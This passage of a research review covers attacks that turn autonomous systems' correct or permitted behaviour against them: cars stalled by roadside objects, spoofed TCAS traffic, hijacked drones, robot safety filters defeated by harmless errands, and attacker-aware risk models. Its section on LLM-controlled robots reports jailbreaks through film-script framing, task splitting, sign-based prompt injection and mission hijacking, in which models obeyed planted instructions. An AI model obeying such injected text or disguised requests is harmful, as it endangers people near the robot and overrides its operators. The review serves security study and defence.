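Wan and colleagues report no false positives, but this depends on accepting their invariants. In one of the nine cases, the car waited for a pedestrian who was standing still near a crossing. Many careful drivers would wait too, because the pedestrian might be about to cross. The parked bicycles are a clearer example of excessive caution, since the car would wait indefinitely for them to move.

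### When is a needless stop dangerous?

Wan and colleagues showed that roadside objects could leave a self-driving car stranded, but they did not demonstrate any injury. In a simulator, they ran the complete Autoware system on a road with a cardboard box on each side. The car stopped about ten metres before the boxes and was still there half an hour later. For a more realistic test, they marked out a 3.5-metre-wide lane in a car park and placed a box and a rubbish bin beside it. A person drove a Lincoln MKZ along the lane while its sensors recorded the surroundings. When the researchers ran Autoware on the recording, it produced a stop decision at every frame. This confirms that the planner reacts the same way to real sensor data, but the software was not driving the car, and the researchers did not test any commercial robotaxi.

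The danger of a needless stop depends mainly on who is nearby. If a car brakes hard on a motorway exit, the driver behind may have too little time to react. A car that blocks a narrow road can force others into the oncoming lane, and one that stops outside a fire station can delay a fire engine. A stop may also endanger passengers who need to get away from someone, as happened in San Francisco.

Production cars have made stops like these without an attacker. Wan and colleagues describe a video of a Waymo taxi that was stuck for more than ten minutes near traffic cones that were not blocking its way. Other drivers had to pass it in the oncoming lane. The car twice requested help from a remote operator, which made matters worse, and a road crew had to come out. The car's display showed the surroundings correctly, so Wan and colleagues suspect the planner was at fault, but Waymo has published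 no explanation that would confirm this.

A developer could reduce the margins, but the car may need them to avoid hitting people in ordinary traffic. Wan and colleagues suggest smaller margins at lower speeds and leave the details to future research.

### Objects that follow the rules

A box beside the road might look suspicious. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested whether a self-driving car could get into trouble even when every object on the street was in a permitted place. The researchers' tool, TrashFuzz, arranges bins, benches, trees and similar objects in a simulator according to 12 rules drawn from Singapore's road and tree-planting guidelines and the advice of waste companies. For instance, a tree must be at least three metres from a lamp post, and bins must be at least half a metre apart and not block the road or footpath.

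When the researchers placed seven objects at random, only 1.6 per cent of the layouts satisfied all the placement rules they checked. TrashFuzz produces only permitted layouts and changes them one object at a time. After each change, it measures whether the car came closer to breaking a traffic law, using a robustness score like the one in *D4+*. The method requires no knowledge of how the driving software works.

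In simulation, TrashFuzz found layouts of objects such as bins that made the Apollo driving system break 15 of the 24 traffic laws the researchers could test. In most cases the car hesitated or failed to proceed, which can break a traffic law. In one case, an arrangement of bins overloaded the perception system and the car treated a red light as green.

The bins were real, but they caused a perception error, so the car as a whole behaved incorrectly. TrashFuzz looked for such errors, whereas PlanFuzz excluded them.

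An attacker who follows the placement rules is also harder to identify. A street that satisfies the rules might cause the same behaviour by accident, and an attacker who knew of such a street would not have to move anything. This resembles the "test set attack" that Gilmer and colleagues describe.

### False aircraft on a collision course

The Traffic Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is the last safeguard against mid-air collisions. Longo, Strohmeier and colleagues (2024), in *On a Collision Course*, describe how it works. Each aircraft sends radio queries to others nearby and calculates their distance from the time they take to reply:

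distance = speed of light × (reply time − fixed delay) / 2

The fixed delay is how long every aircraft's transponder waits before it answers. Dividing by two accounts for the signal's journey there and back. When TCAS estimates that another aircraft could come dangerously close within about 20 to 48 seconds, depending on altitude, it warns the crew. When the time falls to about 15 to 35 seconds, it can issue a resolution advisory, which tells the pilots to climb, descend or adjust their vertical speed. TCAS works independently of air traffic control so that it can catch mistakes made on the ground.

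TCAS cannot verify who sent a reply. For years the distance calculation protected it, because a forged reply that arrived late made the false aircraft seem too far away to matter. Longo and colleagues were the first to overcome this in practice. With an assumed budget of about 10,000 dollars for commercial equipment, they created false aircraft on a collision course and made TCAS issue resolution advisories. They calculated that an attacker could do this from up to 4.2 kilometres away. They also built a separate attack that stopped the crew from using TCAS.

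They carried out these attacks on a certified aircraft test system, not on an aircraft in flight, so evidence of the effect on a flight has to come from other studies. *On a Collision Course* cites an earlier simulation of attacks on ACAS X, the planned successor to TCAS, in which between 44 and 79 per cent succeeded and the aircraft changed altitude by 590 feet (180 metres) on average. *A View from the Cockpit* describes an experiment in which 30 pilots qualified on the Airbus A320 flew a simulator while researchers attacked TCAS and two other safety systems. The attacks significantly affected how the pilots flew.

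A 180-metre deviation in response to a false advisory from TCAS, the collision avoidance system, is usually harmless in an empty sky. Near other traffic, it could bring the aircraft closer to a real one, although TCAS would be tracking that aircraft too. Pilots cannot safely ignore TCAS, because crews who disregarded genuine advisories have died in collisions. Pilots also have only seconds to respond and may not be able to see whether the reported aircraft exists.

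A US government advisory in January 2025 described the weaknesses as a laboratory problem that was unlikely to affect real flights, and offered no mitigation for the false-aircraft attack. On 1 March 2025, several crews approaching Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport received collision warnings about an aircraft that neither they nor the controllers could find. *Unknown Target* (Longo, 2026) reports that the warnings affected ten aircraft over three hours, and that three of them broke off their landings.

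*Unknown Target* argues that the warnings fit a deliberate attack with a transmitter on the ground. Its evidence comes from public flight data. Each aircraft's report of the false target gives a clue to the transmitter's position, and the researchers combined these reports to narrow the source to an area of 4.3 square kilometres near restricted airspace. In a separate experiment, they reproduced the suspected type of attack and made a transmitter seem 1.9 kilometres closer than it was.

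Senator Ted Cruz gave a less sinister explanation at a hearing later that March. He said that the Secret Service and the US Navy had been testing anti-drone equipment and that it had interfered with TCAS. The location of the signals' source does not show why someone sent them. If Cruz was right, the warnings were an accident and not the first attack on aircraft in flight. Either way, a transmitter on the ground seems to have caused real crews to abandon their landings, which the laboratory work had not shown.

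### Steering a drone through its fail-safe

In *Tractor Beam*, Noh, Kwon and colleagues (2019) used drones' protective behaviour to divert them. Consumer drones on autopilot depend on satellite navigation, and they switch to a fail-safe flight mode when they detect an error in it. The researchers grouped drone models by how they behaved in that mode and after the signal returned, then designed false satellite signals for each group. In field experiments and simulations with four popular drones, they could push the drones in a direction they chose.

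Many systems that protect a site from drones make an intruding drone stop and hover, which leaves it above the people it was threatening. Noh and colleagues wanted to move the drone away instead. An attacker could use the same method to send a harmless drone towards a crowd, though their study did not demonstrate any harm to people.

### Access, input and harm

| Case | What the attacker needs | Input | What researchers demonstrated | Harm in the field |
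|---|---|---|---|---|
| DISASTER | A radio transmitter within tens or hundreds of metres | False messages | Emergency responses on test equipment | None in the study; the Dallas sirens caused alarm in a separate case |
| PlanFuzz | Ordinary objects or a car near the victim's route | Valid | Stops and abandoned manoeuvres in simulation; stop decisions on recorded sensor data | None |
| TrashFuzz | Street furniture that he can move | Valid, though perception sometimes misread it | Violations of 15 traffic laws in simulation | None |
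| TCAS | Specialised radio equipment within a few kilometres | False replies | False advisories on a certified test system | Three aborted landings at Washington, cause disputed |
| Drone fail-safe | A transmitter of false satellite signals | False position data | Diverted drones in field experiments and simulation | None |

None of these studies reports an injury. The physical evidence is stronger for the attacks with false inputs, because researchers carried them out on real sensors, avionics and drones. These attacks require radio equipment and some technical skill, and a system that could verify its messages would stop many of them. PlanFuzz's attacker needs only a few boxes or bicycles, and no check for forgery would detect the attack, but the evidence that it could stop a commercial car is much weaker. The attack on the taxi in San Francisco provides some of that evidence, because it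 involved a commercial car on a public street.

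## How can permitted requests lead a robot into a collision?

An attacker has to leave boxes or bicycles beside the road to stop a car the way PlanFuzz does. A robot that takes requests from the people around it is easier to attack, because the attacker can ask it to do something harmless that leaves it badly placed for its next task. This can work even if a safety filter corrects the robot's commands before they reach the motors.

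### How a filter changes a command

A robot's controller repeatedly calculates a command, such as an acceleration for each joint, that brings the robot closer to its goal. A safety filter calculates a danger index, φ, which typically combines the distance to an obstacle with the speed of approach. If φ is positive, the robot is too close to the obstacle for its speed; otherwise, it has enough room.

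Once φ reaches zero, a typical filter replaces the controller's command, u_ref, with the command u that solves this problem:

minimise ‖u − u_ref‖², subject to dφ/dt ≤ −D and the limits of the motors

D is the rate at which φ must fall, which Bao and colleagues call the escape rate. The filter picks the acceptable command closest to the controller's, so the robot continues its task as far as the safety rule allows.

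Sometimes no command is acceptable. Let L_fφ be how fast φ rises by itself, for instance because the robot is coasting towards a wall. Let C, the control authority, be the most that the motors can lower φ per second. The feasibility margin is then:

γ = C − D − L_fφ

At least one command satisfies the filter exactly when γ is zero or more. When γ is negative, a better controller would not help at that moment, because u_ref does not appear in the formula. A humanoid robot also has several danger indices at once, for different body parts and obstacles. Even if each index has a positive margin, the filter can fail to find a command that satisfies them all, because one may require the arm to move left while another requires it to move right.

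Bao and colleagues studied seven filters that share this basic design. The Safe Set Algorithm (SSA) uses a fixed D, while the Sublevel Safe Set algorithm (SSS) makes D proportional to φ, so the robot must retreat faster from greater danger. A control barrier function (CBF) also uses a rate proportional to φ but applies its rule all the time, which limits how quickly φ may rise while the robot is still safe. Each of the three has a "relaxed" version that may fall short of the required rate, but the calculation penalises the shortfall. Projected SSA first finds the smallest shortfall that allows at least one command, then picks the allowed command closest to the controller's. The relaxed and projected filters avoid ending up without a command by weakening the safety rule.

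### A robot approaching an obstacle

The robot in this example, like its numbers, is invented for illustration. It moves in a straight line towards an obstacle and can brake at no more than 1 m/s². With distances in metres and speeds in metres per second, its danger index is:

φ = 0.1 − clearance + 0.5 × speed

D is 0.1. Every second, the clearance shrinks by an amount equal to the speed, so L_fφ equals the speed. Full braking takes 1 m/s off the speed every second, which lowers φ by 0.5, so C is 0.5. The margin is therefore:

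γ = 0.5 − 0.1 − speed = 0.4 − speed

| | Slow approach | Fast approach |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 0.3 m/s | 1.2 m/s |
| Clearance when the filter engages (φ = 0) | 0.25 m | 0.70 m |
| Feasibility margin γ | 0.1 | −0.8 |
| Braking needed to satisfy the filter | 0.8 m/s² | 2.6 m/s² |
| Stopping distance at full braking | 0.045 m | 0.72 m |

The slow robot can easily stop, but the fast one would have to brake at 2.6 times its limit to satisfy the filter. Even if it brakes as hard as it can, it needs two centimetres more than it has to stop, so it hits the obstacle at about 0.2 m/s.

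A harmless errand can turn the slow approach into the fast one. Suppose the robot's goal lies just short of the obstacle, and its controller accelerates at 1 m/s² until the filter engages. If the robot starts from rest about 0.3 metres from the obstacle, it has only reached 0.3 m/s by then. If someone first sends it on a safe errand away from the obstacle, to a spot 1.42 metres from it, the longer run-up brings the robot to 1.2 m/s before the filter engages.

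A negative margin does not always lead to a collision. At 0.5 m/s, γ is −0.1, but the filter engages at 0.35 metres and the robot can stop in 0.125 metres. It will avoid the obstacle if its software brakes fully when it gets no answer.

The filter can also allow a collision while meeting its own requirement. Suppose the robot is moving at a steady 0.4 m/s when an obstacle appears 0.10 metres ahead. The danger index φ jumps to 0.2 and γ is exactly zero, so full braking is initially just enough to make φ fall at the required rate. As the robot slows, gentler braking is enough, and the filter eases off because it changes the controller's command as little as possible. Stopping this way takes about 0.12 metres, so the robot hits the obstacle, though full braking throughout would have stopped it in 0.08 metres. φ fell the whole time because slowing down lowered it by more than approaching the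 obstacle raised it.

A larger D would make the robot brake harder for longer, but at 0.4 m/s any larger D makes γ negative. Bao and colleagues found the same conflict in the filters they analysed. If D is too small, the robot may recover too slowly, and if it is too large, the motors may be unable to produce the required motion. The right value depends on the robot's pose and surroundings, so no fixed value suits every situation.

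Because these filters consider only the present step, a command can satisfy the rule now and still take the robot to a state it can't recover from. *Safe Task Completion via Graph-Based Planning for LLM-Powered Robots* (2026) describes the same limitation in optimisation-based filters, which correct the current action without revising the plan that led to it.

### Two safe goals in an unsafe order

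An attacker who understood these weaknesses would still need a way to get the robot into a bad state. A humanoid's state can include the position and speed of every joint. An ordinary user cannot set these directly and can only give the robot a goal, such as a point for its hand to reach. But the robot's controller then moves the joints to pursue that goal, so an attacker can choose a goal that will lead to the pose or movement he wants.

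Bao and colleagues call this a goal insertion attack. Let x₀ be the robot's starting state, G₁ its original goal and G′ the goal that the attacker inserts. Succ(x, G) is 1 if the robot achieves goal G from state x and 0 if it fails, and T(x₀, G′) is the state in which it finishes the inserted goal. The attack has to satisfy three conditions:

Succ(x₀, G₁) = 1

Succ(x₀, G′) = 1

Succ(T(x₀, G′), G₁) = 0

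Under these conditions, the robot can do both its original task and the errand, but it fails at the original task if it does the errand first. The conditions exclude an errand that is impossible or dangerous by itself, which a simple check might reject. They also exclude an original task that would have failed anyway, since the operator would probably notice the problem without an attacker. The errand does not have to take the robot near an obstacle.

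The robot senses its surroundings correctly, and the person making the request is entitled to make it. In the hospital case, a visitor asks for a glass of water from a robot whose job includes fetching things for visitors.

### What the experiments found

The researchers ran their simulations in SPARK, a testbed for humanoid robots with a set of standard safety tasks. To find out whether these attacks exist, they began with a single obstacle. They tried inserted goals at 5-centimetre intervals in a cube with 30-centimetre sides. For each goal, they looked for an obstacle position where the robot would miss the obstacle during the original task and on the way to the errand, but might meet it on the way back. They found a working attack against all seven filters.

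The test favoured the attack, because the researchers could move the obstacle, whereas the attacker in their threat model has to use the obstacles already there. Some of the original tasks may also have been close to failure. Bao and colleagues list the robot's smallest clearance in them as between 0.02 and 0.27 centimetres. If the unit is right, the robot passed within three millimetres of the obstacle even without an attack.

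In one attack on SSA, an obstacle was in front of the robot's chest, and the task was to move the right arm from below the obstacle to the robot's left. The robot could do this safely. When an extra task first took the arm to the right of the obstacle, the arm came back too fast. SSA commanded the arm away from the obstacle, but momentum carried it into a collision.

The researchers then repeated the attack with different settings. A higher escape rate prevented the failure, but an even higher one caused it again. During the movement, the part of the arm nearest the obstacle changed, for example from the wrist to the elbow, and the motors had less control over some parts than others. At the highest settings, SSA could no longer find a command that met the required rate. Only a narrow range of settings stopped this one attack, and that range would differ for another task or obstacle.

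Bao and colleagues also tested one randomly chosen attack for each filter on a Unitree G1. They used only the upper body and stationary obstacles, partly because a collision or sudden stop could ruin the 50,000-dollar robot. They report that the failures from the simulation also occurred on the real robot. In the SSA trial, the arm completed the original movement without touching the obstacle but hit it after the errand. This is good evidence that the problem exists outside the simulator, but one scenario per filter is too few to estimate how often such an attack would succeed on a real robot.

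The researchers built a tool called SIREN to search for attacks automatically. It simulates an inserted goal followed by the original task and scores the result. A collision scores higher than a timeout, which scores higher than a completed task, and a smaller clearance raises the score. SIREN uses the cross-entropy method, as *D4+* did for malicious driving, to focus the search on high-scoring goals.

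SIREN and a random search each had 125 trials per scenario. SIREN found 3,277 attacks and the random search found 1,760, a ratio of 1.86. Bao and colleagues give this ratio in their introduction, but in their abstract they say SIREN found three times as many, which their results do not support. They also describe 35 scenarios, five for each filter, but list 40 in their results table. The success rates in the table, 65.5 per cent for SIREN and 35.2 per cent for random search, are consistent with 40 scenarios. These discrepancies do not affect the finding that attacks exist, but they are a reason to treat the exact counts with caution. The totals also include runs in which the robot got stuck or ran out of time, so not all 3,277 attacks were collisions.

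The random search may be the more worrying result. It found at least one attack in every scenario, and more than a third of its trials succeeded, so in a vulnerable scenario a visitor could plausibly cause the same failure by accident, depending on what they requested and when. But the researchers chose these scenarios because they were vulnerable. They say that many others allow no attack and that they cannot estimate how common the problem is.

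### What the attacker has to know

The attacker in *Not an Accident* has few powers, but he knows which filter the robot uses, how its makers set it, where the obstacles are, and where the robot's task starts and ends. Bao and colleagues argue that he could learn this by buying the same model of robot and studying its software at home, then observing the building and the robot's routine. He could test errands in a simulation or a physical copy of the scene before making a request. Each SIREN search took about an hour.

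Each step is plausible for a patient attacker, but the attack requires all of them, along with good timing. The robot's scheduler also has to fit his errand in before the task he wants to disrupt. Bao and colleagues assume it will, and don't explain how he would arrange this. They also leave out errors in the robot's estimate of its own position and the obstacles around it. Such errors could spoil a plan that depends on centimetres, but they could also cause unplanned failures.

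According to the researchers, the filters are not yet standard software in commercial humanoids, and industry is still evaluating them. The experiments therefore reveal a weakness in a technology that manufacturers may adopt, but they do not show that people can already attack working hospital robots this way.

### When the request is in ordinary language

The robots in these experiments received goals as points in space. Many newer robots use a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to turn an ordinary sentence into a sequence of actions. This gives an attacker more ways to influence the robot, though not all of them involve permitted requests.

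In *AI robots can go rogue*, Barez (2026) describes how he and his colleagues tried to make AI-controlled robots do dangerous things using only text. The robots refused direct orders to hurt someone, but stopped refusing when the researchers presented the orders as dialogue for a film script. In one trial, a commercial robot dog picked out crowds as the best places for a bomb. No developer would permit that request if its purpose were clear, so the attack depends on disguising the purpose. A better language model could learn to recognise the disguise.

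*Trust in LLM-controlled Robotics* (2026), a survey of attacks on these robots, describes how an attacker can also divide a harmful task into steps that seem innocent. This is closer to goal insertion, because each request might be acceptable by itself. But someone who read all the steps together could work out their purpose, whereas nobody could tell from the words "medicine" and "glass of water" that the robot's elbow would end up in the wrong place.

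Checking a plan's format does little to stop either kind of attack. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026) traces how a malicious instruction could pass through a robot's software. In the robot it models, the input check examines format but cannot distinguish hostile intent from normal task language, and a later component sends out any plan with a valid format.

### Instructions hidden in the scene

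Some robots use a model that interprets camera images as well as text. Such a model can read signs, which is useful at roadworks, but it may also obey a sign put up by an attacker. *CHAI* (Burbano, Ortiz et al., 2025) presents a method for designing such signs. It assumes that the attacker cannot touch the robot or its software, but knows the robot's task and the developers' standing instructions to the model, and can test signs on the model beforehand.

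The method first uses a second language model to propose short commands and improve them based on the target model's responses. An optimiser then searches for the combination of wording and colours that works across many images of the scene. The wording mattered more than the colours. In a test where a drone had to choose a roof for an emergency landing, attacks with optimised colours but poorly chosen words succeeded 6 per cent of the time. Good wording in plain colours succeeded 26 per cent of the time, and optimising both raised this to 73 per cent.

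Burbano and colleagues tested GPT-4o, a commercial model from OpenAI, and InternVL, a smaller model that anyone can download, on images that had not been used to design the signs. GPT-4o gave the attacker's chosen answer in 71 per cent of landing tests, 82 per cent of driving tests and 91 per cent of tests that involved finding a particular police car from the air. InternVL did so in 52, 51 and 67 per cent respectively. But in the driving tests, InternVL gave the dangerous answer 33 per cent of the time with no sign present, so the sign caused only some of its failures there. GPT-4o is no longer current, and its results are a poor guide to how newer models would respond.

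The researchers also tested a small robotic car with another vehicle blocking its way. Without a sign, GPT-4o told the car to proceed in about 4 per cent of cases. The rate was 88 per cent with a printed sign on the other vehicle and 93 per cent with a sign beside the route. These figures seem to count the model's decisions on photographs from the car's camera, not collisions. In a separate simulation that included the flight, a sign diverted a drone to a roof covered in debris in 92 per cent of runs. Without a sign, the drone always chose the clear roof.

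GPT-4o's written reasoning identified the vehicle ahead and included the fact that moving forward could cause a collision. The model still instructed the car to proceed because the sign suggested that this was safe.

It is less obvious whether the sign is a valid input. The camera records a real object and the model reads the words correctly, so a check for forged sensor data would not detect a problem. But a sign that describes a dangerous roof as safe is a false input, as is a police label on a civilian car, because the message leads the model to a false conclusion even though the image is genuine. A sign that orders the car to proceed contains no claim about the world, but it is a permitted request only if the person who put it up has authority to direct the car. The car also behaves incorrectly when it obeys, because its makers meant it to stop for an obstacle it had detected.

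A robot on a public street cannot easily tell who has the authority to instruct it. Burbano and colleagues point out that a smart speaker could accept commands only from members of its household, but a self-driving car may have to follow a sign held by a road worker it has never encountered. A car that refused to read signs would avoid the attack but would be less safe at roadworks.

### Plans that pass every safety check

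An attacker may want to use the robot for his own purposes without causing a collision. Chepuri and Srivastava (2026), in *AuthGuard-R*, call this safety-compliant mission hijacking. In their example, a hospital robot is taking medicine to Nurse Station 101 when its camera picks up a notice that the station has closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The robot can get there without speeding or touching anyone, so a safety monitor would not flag the trip. Even if the notice is genuine, the person who sent the medicine never approved the change.

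They define a successful hijacking as a plan P for which:

X(P) × SA(P) × (1 − AA(P)) = 1

X is 1 if the robot can carry out the plan, SA is 1 if the safety check accepts every action, and AA is 1 if the user authorised every action. The product is 1 only if the plan is possible, passes the safety check and includes an action the user did not authorise.

In a preliminary test, Chepuri and Srivastava tried to change the missions of two language models acting as robot planners, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. The models followed the unauthorised change in 109 of 240 trials, or 45 per cent. No robot moved in these trials, and the two models differed considerably in which changes they accepted. In a conceptual analysis, *Security Risks of Agentic Vehicles*, Eslami and Yu (2025) expect a similar problem in cars with AI assistants, where a slight distortion of what the user wanted could change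 the car's behaviour without triggering the usual detectors.

A hijacked delivery can still hurt someone, such as a patient at Station 101 who urgently needs the medicine. But the notice is not a permitted request, because a notice on a wall has no authority over the delivery. A system that checked who had authorised each change could reject the change.

Such a check would not stop goal insertion. If visitors may give the robot errands, both the request for water and the original delivery are authorised. The robot then does something unsafe by carrying out only approved tasks, whereas the hijacked robot does something safe without approval from anyone entitled to give it. Of the attacks on robots described here, only goal insertion clearly relies on valid inputs throughout. Dividing a harmful task into harmless steps comes close, if the attacker may request every step.

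### Why separate checks do not add up

In *What Breaks Embodied AI Security*, Ma, Guo and colleagues (2026) surveyed research on failures in AI-driven robots' language models and in their physical machinery and controls. They concluded that many failures come from the way these parts fit together.

A typical robot can be divided into three layers. A language model chooses a goal, a planner turns the goal into a path, and a controller turns the path into motor commands. Each layer passes on only part of its information. "Carry this carefully because it is fragile" may become a destination and a speed, leaving the controller with no information about why the speed mattered. The layers also work at different rates, so a plan can be out of date by the time the robot carries it out. As a result, the robot can hurt someone even when every layer does its job properly.

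The same movement can also be safe in one situation and dangerous in another. In Barez's example, a kettle tilts the same way whether the boiling water lands in a mug or on a child's hand. Therefore, neither a list of permitted actions nor a check that approves each action separately can guarantee safety. Ma and colleagues argue more generally that safe actions can combine into an unsafe sequence.

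Goal insertion clearly illustrates their argument about sequences, but it also weakens their contrast between traditional machines and language models. They suggest that engineers can often enforce safety in the control layer of traditional machines, and that language models make this harder by continually changing goals and priorities. Bao and colleagues' attack defeated the control layer without a language model, using two fixed goals and an accurate picture of the surroundings.

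Barez proposes safety layers that do not depend on the AI being right, such as zones around people that a robot's arms cannot enter. Such zones would be a sensible protection against a language model that someone has tricked into ordering the robot to hit a person. But a safety filter is one of the main ways to enforce them, and the filters that Bao and colleagues tested could fail even when every order was harmless.

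## Why do accident probabilities mislead when someone chooses the moment?

A safety filter is one of several safeguards that can keep a mistake from causing an injury. Engineers call a safeguard a barrier if it must fail before an initiating event, such as a human error, becomes an accident. They usually assess a system with several barriers by multiplying probabilities.

For example, a pump at a chemical plant fills a tank, and about once in ten years someone leaves it running when the tank is full. An automatic shut-off should then stop the pump. If it doesn't, an overflow pipe should carry the liquid to a spare tank. Each barrier is out of service 1 per cent of the time, because of maintenance or an unnoticed fault, so it fails about once in 100 demands. The expected number of spills is:

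0.1 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.00001 a year

That is one spill in 100,000 years. But suppose a contractor who is allowed to start the pump wants to cause a spill. Both barriers are out of service together for one ten-thousandth of the year, or about 53 minutes. If he knows when those minutes fall, he can overfill the tank then, and a spill is almost certain.

The calculation assumed that the tank overfills at random moments and at a stable rate, but the contractor controls when and how often it overfills. Even if he knew nothing about the barriers, he could overfill the tank every day and, if nobody stopped him, expect a spill within about 27 years. If he could see that the shut-off was out for repair, one attempt in 100 would succeed.

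The calculation also assumed that the barriers fail independently, which may be untrue even without an attacker, since a crew might service both on the same weekend. If the overflow pipe were also out of service during a tenth of the shut-off's downtime, the contractor would have almost nine hours a year instead of 53 minutes. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, warn engineers not to assume independence. They cite experiments in which different programmers wrote software for the same task. Adding a second program typically made failure ten to 100 times less likely, usually a smaller gain than independence would give, because programmers tend to make mistakes on the same hard cases.

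The 53 minutes are an average, and the attacker may have to wait a long time for both barriers to be out of service at once. In a plant where each barrier goes out once a year for three or four days, the outages overlap only about once in 50 years, for nearly two days. In a plant where each goes out 100 times a year for just under an hour, they overlap about twice a year. Both plants have the same accident rate, but only the second gives an attacker regular opportunities.

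Software usually does the same thing when given the same input in the same internal state, so "one failure in 100 demands" may mean that it fails on one kind of demand every time. An attacker who discovers that kind of demand can use it to cause the failure without waiting for an outage.

### Chosen moments in a driving simulator

Jha, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *ML-driven Malware that Targets AV Safety*, measured how much timing matters in an attack on a self-driving car by comparing chosen moments with random ones, which few other studies have done. Their attack, RoboTack, does not exploit correct behaviour, however, because it uses malware to alter the car's camera images.

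They attacked Apollo, the Baidu driving system that PlanFuzz also tested, in a simulator. For between one and four seconds, RoboTack makes a pedestrian or another car seem to move into or out of the victim's lane, or disappear. It chooses the moment by estimating the victim's spare stopping distance:

δ = d_safe − d_stop

Here d_safe is how far the car can travel without hitting anything, and d_stop is how far it needs to stop comfortably. A small neural network predicts how low δ will be after an attack, and the malware uses this prediction to set the attack's start time and duration.

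| | Chosen moment | Random moment |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 299 of 568 runs (52.6%) | 29 of 568 runs (5.1%) |
| Forced emergency braking | 640 of 851 runs (75.2%) | 230 of 851 runs (27.0%) |

The choice of moment made the most difference when a pedestrian was crossing the road and the malware made him seem to be leaving the car's lane. The car crashed in 84.1 per cent of runs when the malware acted at a chosen moment, and in 3.5 per cent when it acted at a random one. Someone who tested the car by interfering with its camera at random moments would have greatly underestimated the danger.

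The random attacks also had random durations, so the comparison does not fully isolate timing. A "crash" includes any run in which δ fell below four metres, because the simulator stopped when objects came that close. In their abstract, Jha and colleagues use a weaker baseline, in which the target and type of attack were also random. That baseline produced no crashes in 131 runs and makes timing seem even more important than the table does.

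### The same weakness in every machine

Suppose a car's software has a one-in-1,000 chance of containing a serious weakness. If 10,000 cars each ran different software, about ten would be vulnerable, and an attacker would have to find out which. If they all run the same software, the average is still ten, but the actual number is either zero or 10,000.

Identical software also gives an attacker more reason to buy one car and study it. A weakness that ordinary traffic exposes once in ten million journeys would cause about one incident a decade in a fleet that makes a million journeys a year. An attacker who can recreate the conditions can expose the weakness in any of those cars and pick a place where the result is dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues mention emergency braking in the middle of a junction.

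A manufacturer can repair the whole fleet with one update, but the update can introduce new weaknesses. When Bloomfield and colleagues retrained a neural network that recognises malicious computer traffic, its accuracy rose from 97.7 to 99 per cent, but it misclassified 784 of the 170,603 test samples that it had previously classified correctly. They warn that retraining a car's camera software could likewise remove its ability to compensate for a particular LiDAR failure. The car would then be safer on average but less protected against that failure, and an attacker could look for such a weakness.

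### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Security analysts have their own version of the barrier calculation, which they have used mainly for terrorism:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that the attack succeeds if it occurs, and consequence is the loss if it succeeds. The US Department of Homeland Security used methods based on these three quantities to decide which infrastructure to protect first.

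The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2008) objected in *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence"* that the formula ignores correlations between its terms. The tank's average vulnerability is one in 10,000, so if the contractor makes one attempt a year and a spill costs 10 million dollars, the formula gives an expected loss of 1,000 dollars a year. But if he makes that attempt only when both barriers are out of service, the threat is high exactly when the vulnerability is high, and the expected loss is 10 million dollars a year.

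Cox also objected that risks calculated this way cannot be added together. An attacker who can carry out only one attack may threaten two sites, and protecting one may lead him to attack the other. Nor can the owner tell from a high score where spending a given sum would reduce the danger most. Finally, the numbers are subjective and ambiguous.

Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, describe an attacker who strikes only on days when his chance of success is at least p. A patient attacker sets p close to 1 and waits, while an impatient one accepts worse odds. The chance that an attack succeeds therefore depends partly on the attacker's patience, and an engineer cannot determine it by examining the target alone.

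An estimate can also become wrong because the attacker knows it. In another of their examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood. An attacker who knows the ranking avoids the top two, because the defender may have prepared for them, and the bottom two, because they may be too hard. He chooses the third, so the two attacks ranked most likely have no chance of happening.

### Minimising the attacker's best result

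Cox's alternative is to model the attacker's decision. The defender works out the attacker's best response to each possible defence, then chooses the defence for which that response is worst for the attacker. Researchers often call these models security games.

Take a plant with two loading bays and one guard. An attack would injure nine people at bay A or three at bay B, but the guard can prevent any attack at the bay where he is standing. If he guards A with probability q, the defender wants the q that minimises the larger of these two expected losses:

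9 × (1 − q) at bay A, and 3 × q at bay B

The larger loss is smallest when the two are equal, which happens at q = 0.75.

| Plan | Injuries if A is the target | Injuries if B is the target | Attacker's best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always guard A | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Always guard B | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Guard A three days in four, at random | 2.25 | 2.25 | 2.25 |

The best defence depends on what the attacker can observe. The random plan is best against someone who knows the schedule's probabilities but not where the guard will be that day. If the attacker could see the guard before striking, he would always go to the other bay and injure 4.5 people on average, against 3 if the guard never left A. The random plan would also be worse than always guarding A if attackers picked a bay by tossing a coin, because they would then injure 2.25 people on average instead of 1.5.

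Brown and Cox make the same point with larger numbers. An attacker can try plan A, which has a 30 per cent chance of success, or plan B, which has a 60 per cent chance. Either plan, if it succeeded, would kill a million people if the defender did nothing. The defender can reduce the deaths to 100,000 for one plan, or divide the effort and reduce them to 200,000 for each. If the attacker can find out beforehand whether B will work, he will switch to A whenever it won't. Dividing the effort would then save 576,000 lives on average, whereas defending only against B would save 540,000, even though B is more likely to succeed.

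If the defender doesn't know what the attacker can find out, Brown and Cox recommend planning for every possibility and minimising the largest expected loss. Their three cases are that the attacker can research neither plan, only B, or both. On their numbers, dividing the defence keeps the expected loss to at most 144,000 lives in every case, while defending only against B could lose 342,000.

They also suggest that better information can make attackers less dangerous because it leads them to abandon plans that would fail, but their own example doesn't support this. With no defence, an attacker who can research both plans is less likely to attack, but his chance of carrying out a successful attack rises from 60 to 72 per cent.

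*Optimizing Department of Homeland Security* describes models in which the defender invests, the attacker observes and reacts, and, in a further stage, the defender limits the damage. These models suit machines whose operators can intervene after an attack starts. A robotaxi company, for example, might send help. But someone still has to list the attacker's options, and nobody had listed most of the attacks on correct behaviour in recent research until researchers looked for them.

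### The case for estimating attacks anyway

Ezell, Bennett and colleagues (2010), in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk*, defended attack probabilities after a National Research Council committee criticised their use in the US government's bioterrorism assessment. They accepted that attackers adapt, and proposed estimating the probabilities for the current defences and updating them whenever the defences change. Experts could also compare how likely different attacks are, which is easier than giving an absolute probability for each.

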